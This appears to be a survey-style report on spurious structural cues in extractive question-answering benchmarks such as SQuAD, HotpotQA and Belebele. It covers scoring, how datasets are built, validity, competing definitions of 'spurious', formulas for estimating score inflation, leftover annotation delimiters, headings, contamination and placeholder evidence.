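# Spurious structural cues in extractive question-answering benchmarks, and how to detect them by ablation

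## Extractive question answering and its scores

Extractive question answering is a natural language processing task in which a system receives a passage and a question and must answer by selecting a span of words from the passage. Researchers have used the task mainly to test reading comprehension. *QA Dataset Explosion* (Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein, 2021), a survey of the field's datasets, lists extractive answers as one format alongside multiple-choice, categorical and freeform ones.

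A benchmark for the task consists of passages, questions, correct answers and a scoring rule. Its makers want the score to measure an intended skill, usually some form of understanding the passage. But building a dataset can leave regularities in it, called annotation artefacts, and a model that exploits them can select the right words without that understanding. One way to check for this is ablation, which means deleting part of the input and scoring the model again.

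The best-known benchmark is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) introduced in *SQuAD*. The first entry in its training set, which the tutorial notebook *question answering tf.ipynb* prints in full, contains a paragraph about the University of Notre Dame campus. The paragraph mentions a replica of the grotto at Lourdes where "the Virgin Mary reputedly appeared to Saint Bernadette Soubirous in 1858". The question is "To whom did the Virgin Mary allegedly appear in 1858 in Lourdes France?" The gold span, the stretch of text that the annotators marked as the correct answer, is "Saint Bernadette Soubirous". The copy on Hugging Face stores the answer as those three words and the number 515, the character position where they begin.

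### Exact match and token F1

Two scores are standard, and both ignore capital letters, punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match gives a prediction 1 if it equals the gold span and 0 otherwise. Token F1 gives partial credit. It treats the prediction and the gold span as bags of words, without regard to order, and counts the words they share, *c*:

- precision P = *c* / number of words in the prediction
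- recall R = *c* / number of words in the gold span
- F1 = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if they share no words

Suppose a model answers the Lourdes question with "Bernadette Soubirous". Exact match is 0. Both predicted words occur in the gold span, so precision is 2/2 = 1. The gold span has three words, so recall is 2/3, and F1 is (2 × 1 × 2/3) / (1 + 2/3) = 0.8. A prediction that is too long has lower precision instead. For example, "Saint Bernadette Soubirous in 1858" has precision 3/5, recall 1 and F1 0.75. If several annotators supplied gold spans, the scorer uses the best match. The benchmark score is the average over all questions, usually on a scale of 0 to 100.

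Annotators who agree on an answer may still choose different spans for it. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one annotator's answers against the others', people reached 77.0 exact match and 86.8 F1 on the test set. Most mismatches came from including or leaving out inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough".

Language models that generate free-form answers run into this problem more often. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, had eight prompted models answer questions from four datasets and checked 1,288 of the answers by hand. The average correlation with human judgement was only 0.22 for exact match and 0.40 for F1. A model that writes "38 years" where the gold answer is "38" fails exact match. *BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) still reports both scores for QuAC, a benchmark of conversational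 questions.

### How the datasets come about

The most direct method is to pay people to write questions about a passage. For SQuAD, crowdworkers saw a Wikipedia paragraph, wrote up to five questions about it and highlighted the smallest segment that answered each. The common version, SQuAD 1.1, has more than 100,000 questions on 536 articles, and every question has an answer in its paragraph. Artefacts can enter the questions because workers see the passage as they write. To limit this, the SQuAD team disabled copying and pasting and reminded workers to use their own words. Gardner, Berant and colleagues (2019), in *On Making Reading Comprehension More Comprehensive*, argue that workers still had an incentive to paraphrase a sentence closely and replace a noun phrase with a question word. The Lourdes question seems to be an example, since it repeats "Virgin Mary" and "1858" from the sentence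 that holds the answer.

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) uses the same method to test a harder skill, combining facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. It has about 113,000 questions meant to require both paragraphs, which in one version of the test are mixed with eight irrelevant ones. About 6% of the answers in a sample were "yes" or "no", so the dataset is not purely extractive. A crowdworker might write a question that needs only one paragraph. The paper's example is "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?", which a reader can answer from the Iron Maiden article alone. The team set aside 18,089 mostly single-paragraph questions, all from its most prolific workers, as an easy part of the training set.

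A cheaper method is to fill question templates from existing labels, as emrQA does with clinical notes. Artefacts can come from the templates, whose wording repeats across thousands of questions, or from the labels, which determine where every gold span falls. Yang and colleagues argue that the schema of a knowledge base similarly limits the possible questions and answers in multi-paragraph datasets built from it.

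Dataset makers can also turn labelled documents into questions. In CUAD, a collection of contracts with clauses labelled by type, each type becomes one question that is repeated across contracts. This conversion is risky because the question specifies the type of clause to find but includes nothing about the particular contract, so a model can use that type's usual position or layout as a guide to the answer.

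Finally, programs can produce cases that have no answer by editing a passage, editing a question or pairing a question with the wrong passage. The edit or pairing introduces the artefact, since a model may detect the alteration without checking whether the passage supports an answer. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) measured how much easier such cases are than ones people write, by training and testing the same three models on SQuAD with different kinds of unanswerable question added. The best model reached 67.6 F1 when people had written the unanswerable questions, 83.0 when a program had paired real questions with other paragraphs from the same article, and 89.6 when a program had swapped names, numbers and antonyms into real questions.

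### Unanswerable questions

The human-written questions in that experiment are those of SQuAD 2.0, which adds 53,775 unanswerable questions to the original set. If every question has an answer in its passage, a model can pick the span that looks most related to the question without checking that it is the answer. Gardner and colleagues describe span selection as in effect a multiple-choice test with around a hundred options, or far fewer if the model can guess which phrases are likely candidates. Unanswerable questions were meant to make that strategy fail by requiring a model to either select a span or abstain. Workers had to write questions about things the paragraph mentions, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer.

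In SQuAD 2.0, abstaining gets full marks on an unanswerable question and zero on an answerable one, under both exact match and F1. A program that always abstains therefore scores the share of unanswerable questions, which is 50.1% (5,945 of 11,873) in the public development set and 48.9% (4,332 of 8,862) in the test set, so the scale effectively starts near 50. The best of the three models tested in the SQuAD 2.0 paper scored 66.3 F1 on the test set, 17 points above the program that always abstains and 23 below people.

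Questions written by people also contain artefacts. In a sample of 100 unanswerable questions, Rajpurkar and colleagues found that 21% relied on a swapped name, number or date, 20% on an antonym and 9% on an added or removed negation. Another 7% were mislabelled and did have an answer. *Explainable Semantic Text Relations* (2025) cites a study by Yatskar which found that the questions often follow a few patterns that make them relatively easy, such as a jumble of names from the passage or a false premise.

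### Fine-tuned readers and prompted models

These benchmarks test two kinds of system, fine-tuned readers and prompted language models. A fine-tuned reader is a pretrained network trained further on the benchmark's own training set, which contains tens of thousands of passages with gold spans. In the classic design, it outputs the start and end positions of the answer. A prompted language model gets no further training. It receives the passage, the question and an instruction, and writes its answer.

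Fine-tuned and prompted models pick up cues in different ways. Fine-tuning teaches a model to use anything in the input that predicts the gold span, and because the training and test questions come from the same process, an artefact that helps on one set will generally help on the other. A prompted model has not been trained this way, but it can respond to a cue visible in the prompt, such as a heading or a highlighted phrase, or to a pattern in any worked examples. Its pretraining data may also have included the benchmark or the text behind it.

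In *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) tested how a passage's similarity to pretraining text affects model accuracy. They took passages from six benchmarks, found later versions in Wikipedia's edit history, and kept those that still contained the answer. They then measured how similar each version was to the Wikipedia text in a model's training data. Accuracy generally fell as similarity fell. On BoolQ, a yes/no benchmark, one seven-billion-parameter model dropped from 71.1% on the most similar passages to 12.5% on the least similar. People showed no consistent decline, so the edits probably did not make the questions harder to answer. The eight models were small and had public training data, so it is unclear how far the result applies to the strongest models of 2026.

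Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke (2026) compare the two kinds of system directly in *SAGE-QA*. They ran five models on the same 10,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0, then fine-tuned three of them on 87,000 training examples. A system that always abstained would score 50.1 on these 10,000 questions.

| Model | Exact match, prompted | Exact match, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 56.9 | 90.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.3 | 87.5 |
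| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.4 | 94.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.7 | – |

After fine-tuning, an eight-billion-parameter model beats two far more capable ones. Some of what it learned must be the annotators' habits, including where they start and stop a span and when they consider a question unanswerable, so its higher score doesn't show that it reads better. Sekharan and colleagues had another language model judge the answers from Claude and Gemini that had failed exact match. For answerable questions, it accepted about 94–95% of these answers as complete and supported by the passage, but only 36–41% as equivalent to the gold spans. Many were therefore acceptable answers that differed in substance from the annotators' answers.

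The judge also accepted over 90% of the answers that the two models gave to questions labelled unanswerable, so the judge may be lenient or the labels may be wrong. Wrong labels are plausible because the accepted answers amount to 7.7% of all the questions with that label for Claude and 10.3% for Gemini, not far from the 7% labelling error in the hand-checked sample of 2018. But nobody has shown that the accepted answers reflect the same kind of labelling mistake, and a single model's judgment is weak evidence that any particular answer is correct.

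### Construct validity

A test has construct validity if its scores measure the skill it is meant to measure. The term comes from psychological testing, where researchers cannot observe a trait such as intelligence directly and have to infer it from a test. A model could reach an exact match score of 90 on SQuAD through reading comprehension or through some narrower ability that produces the same spans, so a high score alone is not enough to establish reading comprehension.

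Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well the makers of language-model benchmarks deal with the problem. They searched the proceedings of six leading conferences up to 2024, screened 2,189 articles, and had 29 experts review the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark. The reviewers recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks, how it scored them and what its authors concluded.

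Nearly every article had at least one weakness. About 78% defined the ability they meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. About 43% reused data from earlier benchmarks, which can carry old artefacts into new tests. Exact match was the most common score: 81% of the benchmarks used it, and 41% used no other score.

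These figures describe reporting and design, not how many benchmarks have artefacts, and they involve a good deal of judgement. On the 46 articles that two people reviewed, agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) uses the scores from 56 benchmarks to examine validity, on the principle that a benchmark's results should correlate with those of tests for similar abilities and not with those of tests for different ones.

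Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, of which the most relevant to extractive question answering is to measure only the intended ability. They advise benchmark makers to control for unrelated tasks that could affect the result, separately test any skill the format requires, and check whether a model's errors come from something other than the intended ability.

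## When a cue is spurious and how much it adds to a score

A cue is any feature of the input that helps predict the gold span. Many cues are a normal part of reading. For example, a reader who sees "to whom" in the Lourdes question knows to look for a person. A cue is spurious if it comes from how the dataset was made and would not help a reader find the answer in the intended use. It is structural if it lies in the text's layout, markup, template, pointer or position rather than its wording. A model that follows a spurious cue instead of using the intended skill has learned a shortcut.

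Researchers often use "spurious" more loosely. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) starts from the informal sense of a model depending on something that an analyst thinks should not matter. For *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) surveyed 287 papers to see how researchers used the term. Only 12 papers relied on the statistical sense, a correlation with no causal link behind it. Researchers also called a correlation spurious because it would not hold on new data (126 papers), was irrelevant to the task (104), was harmful (80), or was something a person would not use (53). Some papers gave several reasons.

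Educational testers call the same problem "construct-irrelevant easiness." In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick used the term for cases where "extraneous clues in item or task formats" let people answer correctly without the ability being tested. Messick added that what counts as irrelevant is contentious, which is why the definition above mentions the intended use. Nobody can settle whether a cue is spurious until a benchmark's makers say what the score is for.

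### Brackets, headings and red text

A bracket left by an annotation tool is the easiest case. Suppose annotators select answers in a program that puts square brackets around each selection, and some of the brackets remain in the exported passages. These brackets are spurious because they come from the annotation and won't appear in the documents that people will later ask about.

"The making of the dataset" has to include the choice and mixing of sources, as well as the labelling, to cover a well-known example from medical imaging. Bell and Wang recount a study by Zech and others of a model that learned to detect pneumonia from chest X-rays taken at three hospitals. The model relied on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, because the token's position and the rate of disease both differed between hospitals. The dataset's makers had not put the token there, but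 they made its position predictive by pooling the hospitals' images.

Headings are harder still to classify. Suppose an insurance policy has the heading "Exclusions" above a list that includes "flood damage", and the question is "Which losses does the policy not cover?" Without the heading, nothing in the list supports the answer. In a contract with the heading "Governing law" above the sentence "The laws of Delaware govern this agreement", the heading only helps a reader find the sentence. Neither heading is spurious if the system will work on documents that have such headings. They are spurious if the dataset's makers inserted them, or if the makers want to know how well a model finds clauses in letters and emails that have no headings. A genuine heading can also come with a spurious regularity. If annotators always chose the first sentence beneath it, a model can learn to choose that sentence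 regardless of what it means.

### Formatting as evidence

Formatting can be part of a text's meaning, as when red marks a binding rule. Companies usually pass Word files to a language model through a converter, and many converters keep the words but lose their colour. Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) measured the effects of this loss in *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads*. They scanned 6,462 policy documents and found deliberate red text or highlighting in 32.8%, and in 10.3% it fell on a sentence that expressed an obligation.

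They built a test from 84 documents in this collection, whose writers had marked 332 requirements in red or with highlighting and left 4,192 plain. The model had to list every requirement that the writer had singled out for special attention. The correct answers came from the formatting data in each file, and a program scored the output by looking for the opening words of each marked requirement. In the main comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 answered the same question about the same 76 documents, and only the converter varied. F1 here is calculated over whole requirements, rather than over words as in SQuAD.

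| Converter | Keeps colour and highlighting | F1 | Precision | Plain requirements wrongly listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Amazon team's parser | yes, and adds labels such as "critical warning" | 0.690 | 0.824 | 1.1% |
| docx2python | yes | 0.586 | 0.797 | 1.0% |
| docling | no | 0.150 | 0.196 | 4.3% |
| Plain text | no | 0.075 | 0.437 | 0.5% |

The team was testing its own product, but docx2python, an independent tool, also did far better than the two converters that lose the colour. None of six models from two vendors scored above 0.075 on plain text. A classifier trained on the labels and using only the wording ranked marked requirements above plain ones just 66% of the time, where chance is 50%, and a rule based on urgent-sounding words did so 51% of the time.

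Zhao and colleagues then removed one kind of formatting at a time and left every word in place. Removing highlighting lowered the average F1 per document by 0.302, and removing colour lowered it by 0.262. Each removal lowered F1 on the documents that used that kind of formatting. Without colour, F1 on colour-marked documents fell from 0.699 to 0.214, while F1 on highlighted documents stayed at 0.694.

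Removing bold, italics, monospace or strikethrough changed F1 by at most 0.003. The researchers attribute this to writers using bold too freely for it to signal much. A simpler explanation is that only red text and highlighting were labeled as marks, so bold had little chance to matter. The large effects are also partly built into the task, because the question is about the marking and the answers come from it. The experiment is good evidence that a formatting mark can make an answer correct, and that deleting such a mark as a precaution would ruin the task. It does not show how often formatting matters for ordinary questions.

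The same red could be spurious for another question. If annotators had coloured the answer to "How long must staff keep records?" while labelling it, the colour would reveal the answer even though it has nothing to do with records.

A meaningless tag counts as a cue in this report only if it helps predict the gold span. An early version of the Amazon parser attached colour tags to ordinary black text in tables, and Zhao and colleagues call these tags "spurious cues". After they fixed the fault and repeated their test of whether the added labels help, the estimated benefit barely changed, from 0.084 to 0.085.

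### The dispute over the word "spurious"

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a much stricter standard. They argue that in a test of language understanding, every correlation between a single feature and the label is spurious. Their example is the word "amazing" in a film review. It usually goes with praise, but a competent reader knows that it can follow a negation or be sarcastic, and so would not decide on that word alone. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature gives any information about the label. With two equally common labels, that means

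p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature xᵢ,

where y is the label and xᵢ is the presence of, say, one word.

Real datasets depart from this because of how people write and choose examples. Gardner and colleagues model the process as an annotator who draws examples at random and, whenever a certain word appears with a negative label, throws the example away with probability r and draws again. In the resulting dataset, the share of examples with the word that are positive is 1/(2 − r). It is 0.5 when r is 0 and approaches 1 as r rises. Collecting more data in the same way leaves that share unchanged and makes the bias easier to detect. Their test for an artefact is

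z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where n is the number of examples with the feature, p̂ is the share of them that have the label, and p₀ is the share expected if the feature were uninformative.

The same test works for a formatting mark if each sentence of a passage counts as an example and the label is whether the sentence contains the gold span. Suppose every passage has ten sentences, so p₀ is 0.1, and marked sentences contain the answer 15% of the time. Then z is 2.9 with 300 marked sentences and 9.1 with 3,000, and a z of 9.1 is very unlikely to be due to chance. On the strict view, the mark is then an artefact, whether it is a leftover bracket, a lawyer's heading or red text on a binding rule.

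Gardner and colleagues soften the claim twice. They accept that relying on "amazing" is useful if the goal is an accurate review classifier rather than a test of linguistic competence. They also exempt some highly predictive word pairs in their analysis of where prepositional phrases attach in a sentence, because grammar nearly determines the answer. Both concessions depend on judgements about purpose and subject matter, which a purely statistical definition was supposed to avoid.

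*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) distinguishes two properties of a feature. A feature is informative if it helps predict the label on its own. The label is counterfactually invariant to the feature if changing the feature would not change the correct label. Suppose reviewers like pizza, so most sentences about pizza are positive. The word "pizza" is then informative, but replacing it with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" doesn't change the sentiment, whereas replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. For Eisenstein, the artefacts worth removing are those like "pizza", which are informative even though the label is invariant to them.

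Eisenstein also shows how hard the strict standard is to meet, using a toy grammar in which each review joins a subject, a plain or negated verb and an adjective. The verb and the adjective would each be uninformative about sentiment only if happy reviewers wrote "wasn't disappointing" as often as "was great", and unhappy ones wrote "wasn't great" as often as "was disappointing". Real reviews aren't balanced this way, and annotator bias isn't the reason. Even with this balance, changing the verb or the adjective would still flip the sentiment. Statistics on single features therefore can't identify the harmful correlations, and Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness can't be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the task.

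The invariance view gives more sensible results for formatting. Deleting a leftover bracket doesn't change which answer is right, so a bracket that predicts the answer is an artefact. Removing the red from a rule in the Amazon test does change the right answer, because the author no longer singles the rule out, so the colour is a legitimate cue. The "Exclusions" heading is legitimate for the same reason. But the "Governing law" heading counts as spurious on this view, because the sentence beneath it would be the right answer anyway, even though a lawyer would use the heading to find that sentence. Eisenstein distrusts such correlations mainly because they tend to break when the text comes from somewhere else. A convention that holds across the contracts a system will meet is much safer to rely on than reviewers' taste for pizza. Whether the heading is spurious therefore depends on the system's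 intended use, which the definition at the start of this section considers and invariance alone does not.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish features by two probabilities. The probability of necessity is how likely the label is to change if the feature changes, and the probability of sufficiency is how likely adding the feature is to produce the label in an example that lacks both. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, so they call it irrelevant. The word "not" can be necessary without being sufficient. For their experiments, they made an irrelevant feature by adding two exclamation marks to a quarter of the examples in a dataset of sentence pairs, and 90% of the examples they added them to had the label "neutral". A leftover bracket is close to this kind of feature. Removing an irrelevant feature should not change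 a good model's answers, but removing a necessary one should change even a perfect reader's answers, so a fall in score after removing a necessary feature is not evidence of a shortcut.

### Counting how often a cue applies and how often it is right

How much a cue can help depends on how many questions it applies to and how reliably it points to the answer. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, defined measures of both for a task in which a model reads a claim and a reason, then chooses which of two warrants, or unstated assumptions, connects them. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

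For a word k and a dataset of n items, with 1[…] equal to 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, the measures are:

- applicability: αₖ = Σ 1[k occurs in exactly one of the two warrants]
- productivity: πₖ = Σ 1[k occurs only in the correct warrant] / αₖ
- coverage: ξₖ = αₖ / n

A word is worth following if its productivity exceeds chance, which is 1/2 here. The strongest single word was "not". Over the whole dataset, the rule of picking the warrant with "not" covers 64% of the items and is right on 61% of those. Following this rule and guessing on the rest would score 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.57, only seven points above chance. In the test set alone, the productivity of "not" was just 52%.

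So "not" alone cannot explain why BERT reached 77% in its best run, three points below untrained people. Niven and Kao attribute the result to many such cues combined. BERT reached 71% when given only the warrants, with no argument to match them to. They also built a mirrored dataset by adding a copy of each item with the claim negated and the correct warrant switched, so that every word was equally associated with both answers. BERT's best score on it was 53%. The example is extreme, but it shows that searching for one dominant cue can miss most of the problem.

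These measures need some adjustment for extractive questions, because a passage offers far more than two possible answers. One way is to divide each passage into stretches, such as sentences, and count a mark as applicable if it singles out exactly one of them. Then:

- applicability is the number of questions whose passage has the mark on exactly one stretch
- productivity is the share of those questions for which the marked stretch holds the gold span
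- coverage is applicability divided by the number of questions
- chance is the average of 1/s over the applicable questions, where s is the number of stretches in the passage

Suppose 300 of 1,000 ten-sentence passages have one bracketed sentence, and the bracketed sentence holds the answer in 270 of them. Coverage is then 0.3 and productivity 0.9, against a chance level of 0.1. A bracket around a whole sentence helps less with exact match than a bracket around the answer itself, because the model still has to find the span within the sentence. Some marks appear on every stretch of text and are useful only in combination with the question. For example, if every clause has a type label and the question repeats one of the labels, the cue to count is the match between the question's label and the clause's.

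### The gain in score

Productivity and coverage describe the dataset. A model may ignore a cue, or may have answered the same questions correctly anyway, so the effect on a score has to come from the model's own results. Let

- q be the share of questions with the cue (its coverage)
- A₁ be the model's accuracy on those questions with the cue present
- A₀ be its accuracy on the same questions with the cue absent
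- B be its accuracy on all other questions

The benchmark score with the cue is qA₁ + (1 − q)B, and without it qA₀ + (1 − q)B. The second term cancels when one subtracts, which leaves

gain = q × (A₁ − A₀).

The formula works for exact match and for F1, since both are averages over questions. It also implies that a cue found in 5% of the questions can add at most five points to the score.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and 300 of them have a leftover mark. A model gets 95% right when the mark is present and 60% when it is absent. It answers 285 of the marked questions and 420 of the others correctly, so it scores 70.5%. Without the mark it would have scored 60%, so the mark adds 0.3 × (95 − 60) = 10.5 points.

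That figure assumes the model would also get 60% on the marked questions if the mark were removed, but marks seldom fall at random. If annotators left them mainly on easy questions, and the model would get 80% of those right without the mark, the gain is only 4.5 points. If the marked questions are hard and the model would get 40%, the gain is 16.5 points. Comparing marked questions with unmarked ones can't distinguish these cases. Cue ablation measures A₀ directly by removing the mark and testing the model on the same questions again.

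Removing the cue must also leave the evidence intact and introduce no new cue, and the scoring must treat both conditions alike. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) describes a test in which all 800 of a model's answers were right, but the scoring program marked only 154 of 400 correct with no hint and none of 400 with a misleading one. The model had often added a bracketed source label, as the prompt requested, and the program had treated the label as part of the answer. Because the hint affected how often the label appeared, it seemed to lower accuracy by 38.5 points.

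For a fine-tuned reader, the effect of removing a cue depends on whether it is removed from the test alone or from the training data as well. Inflation is the part of a score that would vanish if the spurious cue were absent from both. Suppose the model in the invented case would have scored 63% on every question if trained without any marks. Its inflation is then 70.5 − 63 = 7.5 points, less than the 10.5 from the formula, because training with the marks also lowered its score on the unmarked questions. A model trained on marked passages might do much worse when the marks are removed at test time, and then the formula would overstate inflation by more. Prompted models mostly avoid this complication because they aren't fine-tuned.

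Gains from different cues don't simply add up. If a bracket and a heading both point to the same answer, removing just one may not lower the score because the other still works. Only removing both would show how much they add.

### Wrong answer keys and contamination

Wrong answer keys also distort scores, and deleting a cue doesn't fix them. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (Zhang, 2026) corrected 106 of the 1,082 annotations in a benchmark of questions about long documents, including 26 where the question was sound but the recorded answer was wrong. In one, Amazon's allowance for returned goods fell from 156 to 62 between 2016 and 2017, a change of −60.3%, but the key gave 60.3%. Unlike a spurious cue, which raises the score of a model that hasn't read the passage properly, an error like this lowers the score of one that has. Zhang points out that it doesn't affect a weak system, which would have missed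 the question anyway. The 26 wrong answers alone would lower a perfect reader's score by 2.4 points. Zhang found the errors by checking questions that one system had answered confidently and got wrong, so the rate across the whole benchmark is unknown.

The two faults can combine. If an annotator selects the wrong span and the tool leaves a bracket around it, a model that picks the bracketed span gets full marks for a wrong answer.

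Contamination means that test questions were in a model's training data, so the model can recall the answers. Messick counts both passages a test-taker already knows and clues in the format as construct-irrelevant easiness. But leaked questions help only the models that trained on them, while a bracket can help a model on a question it has never seen.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looks for leaks by giving a model a few solved examples and a test question, then letting it keep writing after it answers. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. Of four models tested on 20 benchmarks, the worst was ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, which reproduced 85.4% of the questions in OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science benchmark. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, the four models reproduced only 1.9–3.3%. These figures are minimums because a model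 may have memorized a question without writing it out.

The paper then recomputes each score with every leaked question counted as wrong, which lowers ERNIE's average from 85.2 to 68.6. This correction is harsher than the gain formula because it assumes the model would have failed every leaked question without the leak. In the invented case, it would subtract 28.5 points for the 300 marked questions, although the mark added only 10.5.

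## Formatting marks as cues

Formatting marks, such as brackets, heading signs, bullets and HTML tags, record the structure or labelling of a text. They can enter a benchmark when its makers collect documents, convert them, label the answers or prepare the input for a model. Some marks carry meaning, like the red text that Zhao and colleagues studied, while others are only by-products of these steps.

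### Delimiters around the answer

Annotators often type a pair of delimiters around the answer, which a program later uses to find the gold span and then deletes. If the deletion fails, the model receives a passage with the answer already marked. In an invented example, the question is "When did the harbour board replace the lamp?" and the delimiters still enclose the date in the passage.

With the marks left in:

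> The lighthouse at Carrow Point opened in 1871. Storms damaged the tower in 1894, and the harbour board replaced the lamp in `$!1902!$`. The last keeper left in 1968.

With the marks removed:

> The lighthouse at Carrow Point opened in 1871. Storms damaged the tower in 1894, and the harbour board replaced the lamp in 1902. The last keeper left in 1968.

In the clean version, a reader has to work out which of four years belongs to the lamp. When the answer is marked, a model can learn to copy the text between the marks and be right even without the question. Copying is less reliable if one copy of the passage contains the marked answers to several questions, but the model still has only a few candidates.

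In *From Multiple-Choice to Extractive QA*, Lynn, Altakrori and colleagues (2024) had annotators type these marks to convert part of Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test in 122 languages and language variants, into a span benchmark in English and Modern Standard Arabic. A program could not simply search the passages for the correct choices, because the wording often differs. For example, the correct choice for what Homer was unable to do is "See", while the passage calls him a "blind poet".

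A keyword filter cut the 900 questions to 415 by removing types that don't suit span selection, such as "Which of the following". Eleven annotators then marked the English answers in a second copy of each passage, typing `$!` before the answer and `!$` after it. They rejected 86 questions, which left 329. For the Arabic version, a program translated each English answer, searched the Arabic passage for the closest match and put the marks there. If it found no match, it estimated the position from the English. Native speakers then checked the marks and moved them where necessary.

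Working in a copy keeps the original passage clean, but someone still has to turn the marked copy into an answer and a position, which can introduce errors. They might export the wrong copy, or search only for well-formed pairs of marks and miss a typing error. In one example printed in the paper, the mark after "in La Plata" is `$!` instead of `!$`. They might also take the answer's position from the marked copy, where it starts two characters later than in the clean passage.

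Lynn and colleagues don't report any marks left in the released data. Their test scores were unlikely to reveal a leak, because the readers they tested had trained on other datasets and had no chance to learn what the marks meant. The scoring would also have hidden a leak, because it ignores punctuation and counts a prediction of `$!bits!$` as an exact match for "bits". Finding leftover marks requires searching the passages themselves.

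A better safeguard is to compare the marked text with the original. The prompt in *SEER* (2025), a benchmark in which language models mark the parts of a text that express emotion, tells the model to remove the asterisks it added and check that the remaining text is identical to the input. A program could make the same comparison for annotators' copies, and more reliably.

Translation is another source of delimiters. To translate a labelled dataset, some researchers put markers around each labelled span, translate the whole sentence and use the markers to find the span in the translation. *Contextual Label Projection for Cross-Lingual Structured Prediction* (2023) gives the example of "South Florida" between two numbered markers, which a later step has to remove. *Cross-Lingual Transfer for Low-Resource Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that translation systems frequently drop the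 markers. If only one of a pair survives and the clean-up program looks for pairs, that marker could remain beside the answer. The method is still in use, and *Just Use XML* (2026) argues that translating text and labels together has advantages if the system has the right training.

### Headings, lists and titles

Headings and list marks coincide with answers because writers use them for particular kinds of content. *Mining Procedures from Technical Support Documents* (2018) reports that nearly all the procedures on technical support web pages appear as lists. A model trained on such pages could learn to answer questions beginning "How do I" with the nearest list. This can fail when a page has one list for installing a printer and another for removing it.

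Model builders sometimes add formatting marks on purpose. Natural Questions pairs real Google queries with whole Wikipedia pages, and the answers tend to lie in the first few paragraphs and tables. Alberti, Lee and Collins (2019), in *A BERT Baseline for the Natural Questions*, therefore put a numbered token at the start of every paragraph, table and list. A model can use these tokens to prefer the first paragraph regardless of the question. The system scored 52.1 F1 on short answers in the test set, against 35.1 for the best earlier baseline, but it also used a much stronger pretrained network. The paper reports no run without the tokens, so their contribution is unknown.

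Title prefixes arise in a similar way. A paragraph taken from the middle of an article may refer to "he" or "the band" without a name, so *A Simple Yet Strong Pipeline for HotpotQA* (2020) adds the article's title, in its own pair of tags, to each paragraph it selects. A model could learn to match a name in the question to a title and choose any span of the right type from that paragraph. For "When was Iron Maiden formed?", it would take a date from the paragraph titled "Iron Maiden" without checking what happened on that date.

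A title prefix would be much more revealing if only some paragraphs had one. For example, if a dataset's makers took the paragraphs with answers from a file with titles and the irrelevant paragraphs from a file without them, a model could identify the paragraphs with answers by checking for a title. The HotpotQA system avoids this by adding a title to every paragraph it selects.

Removing a heading's markup may not remove the cue. In *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, Freeburg (2026) studied headings in the text used to pretrain language models. A copy of *Moby-Dick* without Markdown signs still has "CHAPTER 1. Loomings." on its own line, so the boundary is as visible as before. In tests on five models with 0.6 to 8.2 billion parameters, deleting the headings made the prose after them harder to predict, but changing their notation had no effect. Freeburg measured text prediction, not question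 answering, but the result is a reason to doubt any ablation that deletes the heading signs and keeps the heading lines.

Different models can also receive the same mark in different forms. Some established span benchmarks contain paragraph tags, and *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* (2021) notes that older models often split such a tag into three pieces, while others receive it whole. A tag might therefore be easier for some models to use as a cue than for others.

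### Placeholders for missing evidence

When a question has no supporting evidence, dataset makers can easily fill the evidence field with a fixed string such as "No evidence found". If that string is part of the input and appears only with unanswerable questions, a model can learn to abstain whenever it appears. A fixed string in the answer field is harmless by comparison. QuAC uses CANNOTANSWER as the reference answer for unanswerable questions, and Zhu and colleagues give a model credit for abstaining if at least half of a question's references are that string.

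Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, tested what models learn from placeholders. Their task was fact verification rather than span selection. A model receives a claim and some evidence, and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is not enough to settle it. Their procedure, NEI-CAP, is named after the label "not enough information" (NEI). Its main idea is to record how the dataset's makers produced the evidence for each NEI case and to report scores separately for each method.

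The main experiments used SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims and research abstracts. Qiu and colleagues made five versions of it that differed only in the evidence for the NEI cases:

- placeholder: a fixed marker, two tokens long
- random: text about something unrelated
- predictable position: sentences from regular places in a document that don't settle the claim
- near miss: text that shares many words with the claim but doesn't settle it
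- cited: text from a document cited for the claim, without the sentences that settle it

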